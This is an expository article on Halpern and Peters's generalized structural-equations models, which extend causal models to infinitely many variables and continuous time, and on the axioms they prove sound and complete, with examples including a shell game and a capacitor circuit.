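# Halpern and Peters on causal models with infinitely many variables

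## What is a causal model, and why are infinitely many variables a problem?

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that can be used to work out what would happen if someone interfered with it. Data alone do not settle that. Records may show that bats appear when the street lamps come on, but the records would look much the same whether the lamps attract the bats or both respond to dusk. What the bats will do if an engineer cuts the power depends on which explanation is right, so anyone who builds a causal model has to choose between them.

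The standard kind of causal model is the structural-equations model (SEM), which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has finitely many variables and an equation for each variable it explains. This works for a lamp with a switch, but much less well for a charging capacitor, whose charge has a value at each of the infinitely many instants in a second.

In *Reasoning about Causal Models with Infinitely Many Variables* (2022), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Joseph Halpern and Spencer Peters of Cornell University gave axioms for a wider class of models, the generalized structural-equations models (GSEMs). They proved that the formulas derivable from these axioms are exactly those that hold in all GSEMs. They had introduced GSEMs in a companion preprint in 2021, later published in a journal as *A Unifying Framework for Causal Modeling with Infinitely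 Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2025).

### Structural equations and a language for them

A structural equations model (SEM) has exogenous and endogenous variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and the model's equations determine the values of the endogenous ones. For example, suppose a street lamp has a light sensor. The exogenous variable U is 1 if it is dark and 0 if it is not. The endogenous variables are S, which is 1 if the sensor reports darkness and 0 if it does not, and L, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The equations are S = U and L = S.

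A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables, here U = 1 or U = 0. An outcome is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables that solves the equations in that context. If it is dark, the only outcome is S = 1, L = 1.

An intervention sets some endogenous variables from outside, replacing their equations with the chosen values and leaving every other equation unchanged. Jamming the sensor at 0 in the dark (written S←0) replaces S = U with S = 0 but keeps L = S, so the lamp is off. Removing the bulb instead (L←0) replaces L = S with L = 0, and the sensor still reads 1. So although L = S is symmetrical as algebra, in the model S determines L but L does not determine S.

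Halpern and Peters use a slightly reduced version of a formal language that Halpern devised for such claims in 2000. The formula [X←x]φ means that φ holds in every outcome of setting X to x. The formula ⟨X←x⟩φ means that φ holds in at least one outcome, and it abbreviates ¬[X←x]¬φ. X may stand for several variables, or for none, in which case there is no intervention. The statement φ is built from statements like L = 0 using "and", "or" and "not", and causal formulas can be combined in the same way.

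For the street lamp, the two kinds of formula agree because there is always exactly one outcome. They can differ when the equations are cyclic. Suppose two relays copy each other, so that A = B and B = A. Without intervention, there are two outcomes, both off and both on, so ⟨∅⟩(A = 1) is true and [∅](A = 1) is false, where ∅ is the empty intervention. If we instead rewire the second relay so that B = 1 − A, the equations have no solution. There are then no outcomes, so every formula [∅]φ is vacuously true and every formula ⟨∅⟩φ is false.

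This cannot happen in an SEM without circular dependencies. We can order the variables so that each depends only on the context and on earlier variables. The first variable then depends only on the context, so we can compute its value and work through the rest one by one.

### Equations with nothing underneath

With infinitely many variables, equations without cycles no longer guarantee a unique solution. Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on each be 0 or 1, with the equations X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, X₃ = X₄, without end. No variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, yet there are two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Computing X₁ requires X₂, which requires X₃, and the chain never reaches a variable whose value is set independently. Intervening with X₅←1 does not solve the problem, because it makes the first five variables 1 but leaves those from X₆ onwards undetermined.

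An infinite set of equations can also have no solution, even when no variable depends on itself directly or indirectly. For example, let each Xₙ be 1 if every later variable is 0, and 0 otherwise. This follows a paradox due to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If some Xₙ were 1, every later variable would be 0, including Xₙ₊₁. But Xₙ₊₁ would also have to be 1, because every variable after it would be 0. So no variable can be 1. But if they are all 0, the equation for X₁ requires it to be 1.

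Continuous time has the same defect. No instant is the last one before t, so there is no natural predecessor to determine the value at t. Suppose a quantity X(t) stays constant unless someone changes it. We could model it with the equations X(t) = X(t/2) for every t above 0, with X(0) exogenous. If X(0) is 0, a history that is always 0 solves these equations, but so does one that is 1 at every later time, because half of a positive number is never 0 and so no equation refers to X(0). Using X(t) = X(0) instead gives a single solution but gets interventions wrong. Setting X(4) to 7 leaves X(5) at its starting value, when it should also be 7.

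One way around this is to divide time into steps, with variables for time 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to some horizon, each depending on those just before. The result is an SEM, provided one also rounds the quantities, since an SEM in Halpern's sense lets each variable take only finitely many values. Peters and Halpern allow for this approach when they write that SEMs do not "(naturally)" capture systems in continuous time. But the physics does not determine the step size, so the modeler has to choose it. An intervention at time 0.05 then needs a new model with new variables, and the rule that leads from one step to the next is usually an approximation whose error depends on the step size.

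### Outcomes without equations

An SEM maps each context and intervention to a set of outcomes, which are the solutions of the equations after the intervention has altered them. Halpern and Peters define a GSEM as any map with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. It doesn't need equations, and the modeller may specify the outcomes however they like.

A GSEM consists of a signature and a function F. The signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the possible values of each, and the allowed interventions. Any of these collections may be infinite. For each context u and allowed intervention X←x, the function gives a set F(u, X←x) of assignments to the endogenous variables. Halpern and Peters require only that the variables X have the values x in every assignment in this set. The set may be empty, or it may contain one assignment or infinitely many.

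One can turn any SEM into a GSEM by solving its equations for each context and intervention and listing the solutions. The endless chain no longer poses a problem, because the modeller can state directly that all zeros is the only outcome when there is no intervention. Restricting the allowed interventions is also useful with finitely many variables, as in a shell game where the winnings depend on which shell the player turned over and not on how the shells end up.

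### From differential equations to a GSEM

The new freedom is useful for modeling differential equations. Suppose n quantities change over time, each at a rate that depends on the current values of all of them: dXᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(X₁, …, Xₙ). The GSEM has an endogenous variable Xᵢ(t) for each quantity and each time t after 0, up to some horizon T. The initial values Xᵢ(0) are exogenous. An outcome is a history, with one curve for each quantity. A history counts as an outcome of an intervention if it meets three conditions.

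- ODE1: It agrees with the intervention wherever the intervention sets something.
- ODE2: At any instant when nobody sets it, a quantity is left-continuous, which means that its value is the limit of its values just before.
- ODE3′: Take any open stretch of time (a, b) in which each quantity is either untouched throughout or held at one constant value. Every untouched quantity is right-continuous at a, differentiable inside the stretch, and obeys its own differential equation there.

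ODE3′ fixes a problem with a weaker condition, ODE3, which imposes the differential equations only during periods without interventions. For example, let dX/dt = Y and dY/dt = X, and suppose an intervention holds X at 0 from time 0 to time 1. No part of that period is free of intervention, so ODE3 would allow any left-continuous curve for Y. Under ODE3′, the equation for Y still applies, so Y stays constant because X is 0.

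These conditions also give a way to compute outcomes when the intervention consists of finitely many settings, each at an instant or over an interval. The procedure divides time at the points where a setting begins or ends. Between two consecutive points, it holds fixed whatever the intervention holds fixed and solves the remaining differential equations from the values at the earlier point. At the later point, each quantity takes its set value if it has one, and otherwise the limit of its values as time approaches that point. The next stretch starts from these values. The histories this procedure can produce are exactly the outcomes of the GSEM.

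Sometimes a stretch has no solution. If dX/dt = X² and X starts at 1, then X = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at time 1. A model that runs to time 2 therefore has no outcome if nobody intervenes. It has one if somebody sets X to 0 at time ½, because X then stays at 0, but it has none if somebody sets X to 10 instead. An intervention at time ½ thus determines whether the model gives any history at all, even for times before ½. One remedy is to give every variable a special value "error" from the start of the stretch that has no solution, which keeps the earlier part of the history. A model can also have infinitely many outcomes. If dX/dt = 2√|X| and X starts at 0, then X can stay at 0 for any length of time before growing as a parabola.

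### A circuit with a weak capacitor

An electrical circuit with a voltage source, a capacitor and an inductor shows the construction at work. Write Q for the charge on the capacitor and K for the current. The equations are dQ/dt = K and dK/dt = V/L − Q/(LC), where V is the voltage, C the capacitance and L the inductance. The GSEM treats V, C and L as quantities whose rate of change is 0. Let all three be 2, and let charge and current start at 0. Then dK/dt = 1 − Q/4, and the charge swings about the value 4 with a period of 4π, or about 12.6:

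Q(t) = 4 − 4cos(t/2), K(t) = 2sin(t/2).

Suppose that the capacitor breaks down if its charge exceeds 6. If no one intervenes, the charge reaches 6 when cos(t/2) = −½, at t = 4π/3 ≈ 4.19, and later peaks at 8. The operators therefore have until t ≈ 4.19 to act.

They might ground the capacitor at time 4, which is the intervention Q(4)←0, but this makes things worse. The intervention doesn't change the current, so by ODE2 and ODE3′ the current continues from its previous value, 2sin 2 ≈ 1.82, while the charge jumps from 1.66 above its midpoint to 4 below it. Once interventions stop, the charge peaks at 4 + √((Q − 4)² + 4K²), provided the circuit runs for a full period. With Q = 0 and K = 1.82, the peak is 9.4. The charge passes 6 again at about t = 6.4.

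Setting the current to 0 at time 4, K(4)←0, works. The charge is then 4 − 4cos 2 ≈ 5.66, which is the peak of its new oscillation. The operators could also open the circuit between times 3 and 4, holding the current at 0. The charge then stays at 3.72 until time 4 and hardly changes afterwards.

| Intervention | Charge at time 4 | Current at time 4 | Highest charge from time 4 on | Breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
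| None | 5.66 | 1.82 | 8.00 | Yes, at t ≈ 4.19 |
| Charge set to 0 at time 4 | 0 | 1.82 | 9.41 | Yes, at t ≈ 6.42 |
| Current set to 0 at time 4 | 5.66 | 0 | 5.66 | No |
| Current held at 0 between times 3 and 4 | 3.72 | 0 | 4.28 | No |

Deciding whether the missing current at time 4 is a cause of the capacitor's survival also requires a definition of actual cause.

The same circuit shows how fixed time steps can introduce errors. Under the simplest updating rule, the new charge is the old charge plus the current times the step, and the current is updated likewise. With a step of 1, the untouched circuit peaks at 12.7 instead of 8. A step of 0.1 brings the peak down to about 8.3. Better rules exist, but the modeler has to choose one, and that choice may affect the answer to a causal question when the peak is near the breakdown level.

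### The price, and some neighbours

GSEMs have no causal graph. In an SEM, one draws an arrow from Y to X whenever the equation for X depends on Y, and if the arrows form no cycles, the result is a directed acyclic graph. Much of practical causal inference relies on such graphs. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, calls acyclicity "load-bearing" for the standard framework. Acyclicity underlies d-separation, a test that uses the arrows to determine which variables are independent given which others. Pearl's do-calculus in turn depends on d-separation. Its three rules rewrite probabilities under intervention, with the aim of reaching an expression that contains only observed probabilities, and each rule applies only if certain variables are d-separated in a graph with certain arrows removed. Researchers can sometimes use these rules to estimate a drug's effect from hospital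 records without running a trial.

A GSEM has no equations and therefore no arrows, so the rules cannot be applied, and the modeller must already know what each intervention leads to. A GSEM can also be much larger than an SEM. With n two-valued variables, each of which can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, there are 3ⁿ interventions. For ten variables, a GSEM needs 59,049 entries in each context, while an SEM needs ten equations. Differential equations avoid this problem because a short rule generates all the entries, but that compactness comes from the differential equations, not from the GSEM.

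Causal models in continuous time can still use graphs. Kalinin does this by unrolling feedback along the time axis, and cites recent work that establishes a do-calculus for stochastic differential equations under explicit solvability conditions. These methods apply to fewer systems than GSEMs but allow more inference about the systems they cover.

The models most similar to GSEMs are the causal constraints models in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018). That paper focuses on equilibrium, the state a system settles into. A causal constraint is an equation together with a list of the sets of variables one can intervene on such that the equation still applies. For example, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price.

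Blom and colleagues proved that SEMs cannot do this job in general. Their example is an enzyme reaction with four concentrations. If an experimenter fixes any three, the fourth settles at a definite value, and these four experiments determine the four structural equations. But where the undisturbed reaction settles depends on the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, at the start. That total appears in none of the equations, so they have many solutions and don't determine which one is right. A causal constraints model adds the conservation of enzyme as a constraint, which is active as long as nobody sets the concentration of either form.

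GSEMs and causal constraints models have the same expressive power if constraints can be arbitrary conditions and each constraints model also includes a list of allowed interventions. A causal constraints model becomes a GSEM when the solutions of the constraints active under each intervention are taken as the outcomes of that intervention. To convert a GSEM into a causal constraints model, we add one constraint for each allowed intervention X←x, active only when an intervention sets exactly the variables X. An assignment satisfies this constraint if it gives X values other than x, or if it is among the GSEM's outcomes for X←x. These constraints only restate the GSEM's table of outcomes, so the theorem does not make either kind of model easier to use. In practice one would choose constraints when one knows the relevant laws and conservation principles, and a GSEM when one can generate the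 outcomes directly. Like GSEMs, causal constraints models lack the graphical reading of SEMs, as Blom and colleagues acknowledge.

In the journal version, Peters and Halpern present GSEMs as a common framework for a family of such proposals. Besides causal constraints models, they list the structural dynamical causal models that Bongers, Blom and Mooij (2018) describe in *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, which represent a system as a collection of random processes with explicit mechanisms. They also list a method from molecular biology that reruns a simulated chemical mixture with some reactions blocked, and hybrid automata, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. They call GSEMs "in a certain natural sense, the most expressive generalization of SEMs".

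If the claim is about inputs and outputs, it is hard to dispute and not very demanding, since any map from contexts and interventions to outcomes is a GSEM if it respects the values that the interventions set. The definition therefore allows some strange models. Suppose that in the dark, the street lamp's sensor reads 1 and the lamp is on. In a GSEM, setting the sensor to 1, the value it already has, can turn the lamp off.

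## Which axioms survive when the equations are dropped?

Halpern and Peters wanted to know which rules of causal reasoning still hold without the equations. For example, a model breaks a rule that holds in every SEM if setting a street lamp's sensor to the value it already has can turn the lamp off. They checked the axioms for SEMs from Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) against GSEMs. The simplest case is a finite signature, which has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values.

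Galles and Pearl introduced the axioms of composition, effectiveness and reversibility, and in 1998 they proved a completeness theorem for models in which the causal order of the variables is known in advance. Their language seems to have had "and" but no "or" or "not". Halpern extended their work by adding these and by covering acyclic SEMs, SEMs whose equations always have exactly one solution, and SEMs in general.

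### The axioms

The table follows Halpern and Peters's version of the axioms, with D5 in a shorter, equivalent form. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "and", "or" and "if … then", and *true* is a formula that always holds.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain logic** | | |
| D0 | Every propositional tautology | Ordinary logic applies to causal formulas |
| D7, distribution | ([X←x]φ ∧ [X←x](φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ [X←x]ψ | One can reason logically about the results of an intervention |
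| D8, generalization | [X←x]φ, if φ is a tautology | Tautologies hold after every intervention |
| **Values** | | |
| D1, functionality | [Y←y](X = x ⇒ X ≠ x′), if x and x′ differ | No variable has two values at once |
| D2, definiteness | [Y←y](X = x₁ ∨ … ∨ X = xₙ), listing all values of X | Every variable has one of its possible values |
| **Links between interventions** | | |
| D3, composition | ⟨X←x⟩(W = w ∧ φ) ⇒ ⟨X←x, W←w⟩φ, if W is not in X | If W can equal w while φ holds, φ can still hold when someone sets W to w |
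| D5, reversibility | (⟨X←x, Y←y⟩(V = v) ∧ ⟨X←x, W←w⟩(V = v)) ⇒ ⟨X←x⟩(V = v), if Y and W are different variables and V = v, which gives the value of every endogenous variable, includes Y = y and W = w | If setting Y to y can give W = w, and setting W to w can give Y = y, with everything else equal, the same outcome is possible when neither is set |
| D6, recursiveness | (X₀ ⇝ X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₖ₋₁ ⇝ Xₖ) ⇒ ¬(Xₖ ⇝ X₀) | No chain of effects leads back to its start |
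| **Effectiveness** | | |
| D4 | [X←x](X = x) | A variable has the value to which someone sets it |
| **Existence and uniqueness** | | |
| D9 | ⟨Y←y⟩*true* ∧ (⟨Y←y⟩φ ⇒ [Y←y]φ), if Y is all the endogenous variables or all but one | Such an intervention has exactly one outcome |
| D10(a) | ⟨Y←y⟩*true* | Every intervention has at least one outcome |
| D10(b) | ⟨Y←y⟩φ ⇒ [Y←y]φ | Every intervention has at most one outcome |

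In D6, Y ⇝ Z ("Y affects Z") means that, under some intervention on other variables, also setting Y changes the value of Z. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets us infer ψ from φ and φ ⇒ ψ.

The least obvious axiom is reversibility (D5). For the two relays that copy each other, A = B and B = A, setting A to 1 gives B = 1, and setting B to 1 gives A = 1. By D5, "both on" must then be an outcome when nobody intervenes. This follows from the equations because the first experiment shows that "both on" satisfies B's equation, the second shows that it satisfies A's, and an assignment that satisfies every equation is an outcome.

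In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), Halpern noted that the reversibility axiom must require W and Y to be different variables, a condition missing from both earlier papers. If they were the same variable, effectiveness would make the "if" part true for every value y, and one could prove that Y has all its values at once. D9 also changed, and in the AAAI paper it covers interventions on every variable. Barbero (2026) reports in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* that Halpern agreed to add an axiom for that case.

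Halpern's theorem concerns universal signatures, in which every intervention is allowed. For these signatures, D0 to D5, D7 to D9 and modus ponens are sound and complete for SEMs. For acyclic SEMs, D6 and D10 replace D5 and D9. D9 is a special case of D10, and D5 follows from the other axioms. To derive D5, suppose that setting Y to y gives W = w, that setting W to w gives Y = y, and that the other variables Z have the values z in both cases. Without cycles, at least one of Y and W does not affect the other; say Y does not affect W. Then W = w even without setting Y. By composition, setting W to w changes nothing, so Y = y and Z = z also hold without setting W.

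### What holds in every finite GSEM

Halpern and Peters proved that D0, D1, D2, D4, D7, D8 and modus ponens are sound and complete for finite GSEMs. Each of these axioms concerns one intervention at a time, as one would expect, because a GSEM is a table of outcomes whose entries the modeler can fill in separately. For example, the outcomes when S is set to 0 don't constrain the outcomes when S is set to 1.

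Soundness is easy to check. D4, for example, is part of the definition of a GSEM. For completeness, it is enough to show that if the axioms do not refute a formula, some finite GSEM makes it true. (If a formula holds in every model, its negation holds in none, so the axioms refute the negation and thereby prove the formula.)

We begin with a formula that the axioms do not refute and go through all the others, adding each one that is consistent with those we already have. For each formula, the resulting set C contains either it or its negation. We then build a model in which an assignment v is an outcome of X←x exactly when C contains ⟨X←x⟩(V = v), where V stands for all the endogenous variables, as in D5. D4 ensures that X = x in every outcome of X←x. By D1 and D2, any statement about the variables amounts to a list of complete assignments, so the formulas true in the model are exactly those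 in C, including the one we began with.

### Composition and the number of outcomes

The strange street lamp shows what we lose when we drop D3, the composition axiom. Suppose that in the dark, the only outcome without intervention is S = 1, L = 1, and the only outcome of S←1 is S = 1, L = 0. Then the composition instance ⟨∅⟩(S = 1 ∧ L = 1) ⇒ ⟨S←1⟩(L = 1) is false, because its antecedent is true and its consequent is false.

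Halpern and Peters call a GSEM coherent if every outcome of X←x in which Y = y is also an outcome of X←x, Y←y whenever the latter intervention is allowed. They motivate this by thinking of the outcomes of X←x as the assignments closest to the actual situation among those in which X = x. If one of these has Y = y, it should also be among the closest in which both X = x and Y = y.

Coherence preserves old outcomes but allows new ones. The lamp would be coherent if S←1 could result in either L = 1 or L = 0, even though the sensor read 1 and the lamp was certain to be on before the intervention.

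D3 captures coherence when all interventions are allowed, because we can add the variables in Y one at a time. When interventions are restricted, an incoherent model can satisfy D3. Suppose the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting A and B to 1 together. If nobody intervenes, A, B and a third variable C are all 1, but after the joint intervention C is 0. This model is incoherent, yet it satisfies D3, which has no instances here because neither A nor B can be set alone. Letting W in D3 stand for several variables fixes the problem.

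The relays with A = B and B = 1 − A violate D10(a) because they have no outcome when there is no intervention. The relays that copy each other have two outcomes, and they violate D10(b) because "A is on" holds in only one of them. These relays are coherent, as all SEMs are. The strange lamp can have exactly one outcome for every intervention and still be incoherent, so neither coherence nor uniqueness implies the other.

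### A shell game that no SEM can describe

In a universal finite signature, a GSEM that satisfies all of Halpern's axioms for SEMs is equivalent to an SEM. We can recover the equation for a variable by setting all the others. D9 guarantees exactly one outcome, which gives the value the equation should assign. By D3, every outcome of the GSEM satisfies the recovered equations, and by D5, every assignment that satisfies them is an outcome.

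This method needs interventions that set all variables but one. The shell game in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) does not allow them. Shell 1 hides a dollar and shell 2 hides nothing. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. She wins the dollar if she picked shell 1. Let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the corresponding shell has been turned over, and let Z be Suzy's winnings. The only allowed interventions are her two choices:

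- S₁←1 has the single outcome S₁ = 1, S₂ = 1, Z = 1.
- S₂←1 has the single outcome S₁ = 1, S₂ = 1, Z = 0.

No SEM with these variables and a single context has these outcomes, because its equation for Z would have to give both 1 and 0 when both shells are turned over. But the GSEM satisfies all the axioms for SEMs. D3, D5 and D9 hold trivially, since each of their instances involves an intervention that is not allowed.

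It follows that Halpern's axioms are not complete for SEMs when some interventions are disallowed. Consider the formula

⟨S₁←1⟩(S₁ = 1 ∧ S₂ = 1 ∧ Z = 1) ∧ ⟨S₂←1⟩(S₁ = 1 ∧ S₂ = 1 ∧ Z = 0).

The formula is false in every SEM with this signature, so its negation is true in all of them. But we cannot prove the negation from the axioms, because the shell game satisfies the axioms and makes the formula true. If every intervention were allowed, we could easily prove the negation by applying D3 to each half of the formula. The two halves would then give different values of Z under the intervention that turns over both shells, which D9 rules out.

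Halpern and Peters write this formula with square brackets, which does not quite work. Suppose an SEM has the equations S₁ = Z and S₂ = Z, where Z is 1 if exactly one shell has been turned over and 0 otherwise. Neither of Suzy's choices then has an outcome, so both halves of their formula are vacuously true. The angle brackets avoid this problem, and the theorem still holds.

Peters and Halpern point out that an SEM can model the game if it has an extra variable for Suzy's action, which determines the winnings and is the only variable that interventions may set. They consider this variable redundant, because the intervention already describes what Suzy does, and find the GSEM arguably more natural. One could reply that the original variables do not distinguish Suzy turning over a shell from the house doing so, and this difference decides who gets the dollar. The example shows that GSEMs can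 describe more than SEMs with the same variables, but an SEM with an added variable can still describe the game.

### Acyclicity without arrows

Without equations, one cannot check which variables each variable depends on, so Halpern and Peters define acyclicity by the outcomes of interventions. Their condition, Acyc1, requires that the variables in each context can be ordered so that, if two interventions differ only in the value to which they set a variable X, the variables before X have the same set of possible *joint* values under both.

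A weaker condition, Acyc2, requires only that the possible values of each earlier variable, taken separately, stay the same. In SEMs the two conditions are equivalent, because Acyc2 already forces every intervention to have a single outcome. Each variable then has only one possible value, so there is only one possible combination.

In GSEMs they can come apart. Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1, and let the allowed interventions set exactly one of them. The outcomes are all the assignments in which C is the exclusive or of A and B, meaning that C is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are equal:

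- C←0 has the outcomes A = 0, B = 0 and A = 1, B = 1.
- C←1 has the outcomes A = 0, B = 1 and A = 1, B = 0.

A and B can each be 0 or 1 whatever value we give C, so the model satisfies Acyc2. But C determines whether A and B are equal, so C cannot come last in an ordering that satisfies Acyc1. The model is symmetric in the three variables, so A and B cannot come last either. Halpern and Peters conclude that the model should not count as acyclic, and that Acyc1 is the right condition.

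D6 only concerns effects on single variables, so they replace it with D6⁺. For every set of variables X₁, …, Xₖ, at least one of them must have no effect on the joint values of the others. Writing X₋ᵢ for all of these variables except Xᵢ, we can express "Xᵢ affects X₋ᵢ" by saying that, for some values x, x′ and y and some further intervention Z←z,

⟨Z←z, Xᵢ←x⟩(X₋ᵢ = y) ∧ [Z←z, Xᵢ←x′](X₋ᵢ ≠ y).

In other words, setting Xᵢ to x allows the combination y, but setting it to x′ rules y out. In the exclusive-or model, A = B = 0 is possible after C←0 and impossible after C←1, so C affects A and B jointly. Likewise, A affects B and C jointly, and B affects A and C jointly, so the model violates D6⁺, as it should.

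The AAAI paper prints square brackets in both halves, which must be a slip. With square brackets, C would affect A and B only if some setting of C left them a single possible combination, but every setting leaves two. The exclusive-or model would then satisfy D6⁺. Square brackets can also make too many variables count as affecting others. A model in which no intervention has any outcomes is acyclic, but both halves are vacuously true in it, so every variable would count as affecting the rest. Beckers's *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024) defines "affects" for single variables with an angle bracket in the first half and a square bracket in the second.

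With this correction, D6⁺ and the axioms for finite GSEMs are sound and complete for acyclic finite GSEMs. The proof puts the variables in order, starting from the last. Applying D6⁺ to all the variables yields one that does not affect the others, and this variable goes last. Applying D6⁺ to the remaining variables yields the second-to-last, and so on.

### Dropping determinism but keeping the equations

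A model can be more general than an SEM without being an arbitrary table of outcomes. Beckers keeps the equations and adds an explicit acyclic graph, but allows an equation to give several possible values. For example, a patient will certainly die without treatment but may or may not recover with it. An ordinary SEM needs an exogenous variable that determines in advance whether the treatment would work, while Beckers's model allows both results without one.

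Beckers proves completeness for two logics of such models. One evaluates formulas in a context, as Halpern and Peters do, and the other in a fully specified actual world. Both include D0 to D8 and D10(a) but not D9 or D10(b), since setting every other variable may still not determine whether the patient recovers. Both are stronger than the logic of GSEMs, even when the GSEMs are acyclic, have finite signatures and allow all interventions. Beckers attributes this to the lack of any connection in a GSEM between what holds after an intervention and what holds after an extension of it, so composition and reversibility fail.

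Both of Beckers's logics also include a stronger form of composition: if W = w and φ hold in *every* outcome, φ must hold in every outcome after someone sets W to w. This rules out the coherent lamp that gains a new outcome. Barbero, who also allows laws with several possible results, rejects it. Suppose a coin was tossed and landed heads. In Beckers's logic for actual worlds, it is then true that the coin would have landed heads if it had been tossed. Barbero considers this a poor guide to action. If the Swiss government tossed a coin to decide whether to attack Luxembourg, and luckily got peace, it should not conclude that tossing coins is a safe policy. Beckers replies that causal inference researchers treat the principle as fundamental, under the name "consistency". As Barbero suggests, the two seem to be answering different questions, Beckers's about the toss that took place and Barbero's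 about what tossing can lead to.

Barbero finds GSEMs "quite unsuitable" for a clear comparison between deterministic and indeterministic laws. GSEMs are so general that even weak forms of composition and reversibility fail, although these weak forms hold in Barbero's own models when the state of the system is known. Because GSEMs drop other constraints on the laws along with determinism, it is hard to tell which changes are due to indeterminism.

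This is a fair objection to using GSEMs for that purpose, but Halpern and Peters wanted to learn what each axiom does. Composition holds in every SEM, so SEMs can't show what it contributes. Among GSEMs, one can add D3, D6⁺, D10(a) and D10(b) in any combination. D3 corresponds to coherence, D6⁺ to acyclicity, D10(a) to having at least one outcome, and D10(b) to having at most one. Halpern and Peters extend this result to infinite signatures.

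Halpern and Peters have less interest in D5 and D9, because D5 always mentions every variable and D9 only applies when at most one variable is left free. But these are the relevant axioms for Barbero's question, because in finite universal signatures they are exactly what a coherent GSEM needs in order to be an SEM. Beckers's models, which have equations but not determinism, satisfy D5 and can violate D9.

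## How can finite formulas axiomatize infinite models?

A formula in the causal language is finite, so it mentions only finitely many variables. A model with infinitely many variables can therefore have properties that no formula expresses. Halpern and Peters give an example with variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each 0 or 1, where the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. In the first model, the outcomes are all the assignments with finitely many 0s. In the second, they are all the assignments with finitely many 1s. The two models have no outcome in common, yet they satisfy exactly the same formulas. Any finite set of variables, say X₁ to X₁₀₀, can have any combination of values in both models, because the variables from X₁₀₁ onwards can all be 1 in the first model and all be 0 in the second. So ⟨∅⟩φ is true in both models unless φ is contradictory, in which case it is false in both.

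This cannot happen if every intervention has only finitely many outcomes. If one model has an outcome that the other lacks under the same intervention, finitely many variables distinguish that outcome from all of the other model's outcomes, so some formula about those variables is true in only one of the models.

A complete set of axioms is still possible, because completeness only requires that we can prove every formula that is true in all the models of a class. The formulas do not have to single out a model.

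### Naming countably many things

Continuous time raises a second difficulty. Instants and real numbers are uncountable, so no list X₁, X₂, X₃, … can include them all. A language with a name for each would have uncountably many formulas, but the completeness proof works through the formulas in a list. Halpern and Peters therefore choose countable sets of named variables, named values and named interventions, and keep only the formulas built from these. For example, one might name the variables at rational times and the rational values. Halpern and Peters point out that in practice nobody needs to say that X = π³ − e.

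The choice must meet a few conditions. If a variable has finitely many values, all of them must have names, and if it has infinitely many, infinitely many of them must have names. A named intervention can set only named variables, and only to named values. If an intervention has a name, every allowed intervention that differs from it in finitely many named settings must have one too. This last condition matters for composition (D3), which adds one setting to an intervention.

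A named intervention may set infinitely many variables. Effectiveness, [X←x](X = x), would then be infinitely long and so not a formula, but we can state it for one variable at a time, as Halpern did in 2000.

The restricted language excludes some natural interventions. In the circuit with the weak capacitor, the operators could save the capacitor by holding the current at 0 from time 3 to time 4, but the language cannot name this intervention because it sets uncountably many variables. It can name the intervention that sets the current to 0 at time 4, which would also save the capacitor.

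### A rule to replace an infinite disjunction

The axiom of definiteness (D2) requires a variable to have one of its possible values, and it lists them all. If X has infinitely many values, the list is infinite, so D2 is not a formula. The axiom can't be written as "there is an x such that X = x" either, because the language has no quantifiers.

Halpern and Peters replace D2 with a rule of inference, D2⁺. Take a formula φ ⇒ [Y←y]ψ and a finite set S of named values of X. The set must contain every value of X that the formula mentions and, if there are any others, at least one that it does not mention. Suppose we have proved

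φ ⇒ [Y←y](ψ ⇒ X ≠ x)

for every x in S. We may then infer φ ⇒ [Y←y]¬ψ.

The rule relies on symmetry. Suppose X can be any whole number, φ and ψ mention only the values 0 and 1, and we have proved that X cannot be 0, 1 or 2 if ψ holds. Nothing in φ or ψ distinguishes 2 from any larger number. If we exchange 2 and 17 throughout the proof, for example, we get a proof that X cannot be 17 either. So ψ rules out every value of X, and since X must have some value, ψ cannot hold.

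D2⁺ has to be a rule about what we can prove, because the corresponding implication is false in many models. In a model where X is always 5, X ≠ 0 is true, but it doesn't follow that X has no value. The rule does not apply here because X ≠ 0 is false in other models and so is not provable.

For a variable X with finitely many values, we can derive D2 from D2⁺. We let S contain all the values and let ψ be the conjunction of the formulas X ≠ x for x in S. Then ψ ⇒ X ≠ x is a tautology for each x in S, so D2⁺ implies that ψ is false after every intervention, which is D2.

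The symmetry disappears if the language includes comparisons of size. Halpern and Peters give the example of X > 2, with S = {1, 2}. The formula contains 2 but not 1, and if X > 2, then X is neither 1 nor 2. D2⁺ would then let us conclude that X is never greater than 2. This is wrong because 1 does not represent all the numbers missing from the formula; 3 is also missing, and it is greater than 2. Halpern and Peters think the rule can be extended to ">" and other "nice" relations, but they do not pursue this. As it stands, the language cannot express that the charge on the capacitor exceeds 6 unless the modeler adds a two-valued variable for whether it does.

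### The theorem for infinite models

The basic system now consists of D0, D1, D4, D7, D8 and modus ponens, with D2 for variables that have finitely many values and D2⁺ for the rest. Halpern and Peters's main theorem is that this system is sound and complete for all GSEMs with a given signature, finite or infinite, in the language of named things. We can add any combination of D3 (for coherence), D6⁺ (for acyclicity), D10(a) (for at least one outcome) and D10(b) (for at most one). This gives sixteen systems in all, and each should be sound and complete for the GSEMs with the corresponding properties.

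In an infinite signature, each instance of D6⁺ covers only finitely many variables, finitely many values for each, and finitely many further interventions. But acyclicity concerns all the variables before X, and there may be infinitely many of them, which complicates the proof.

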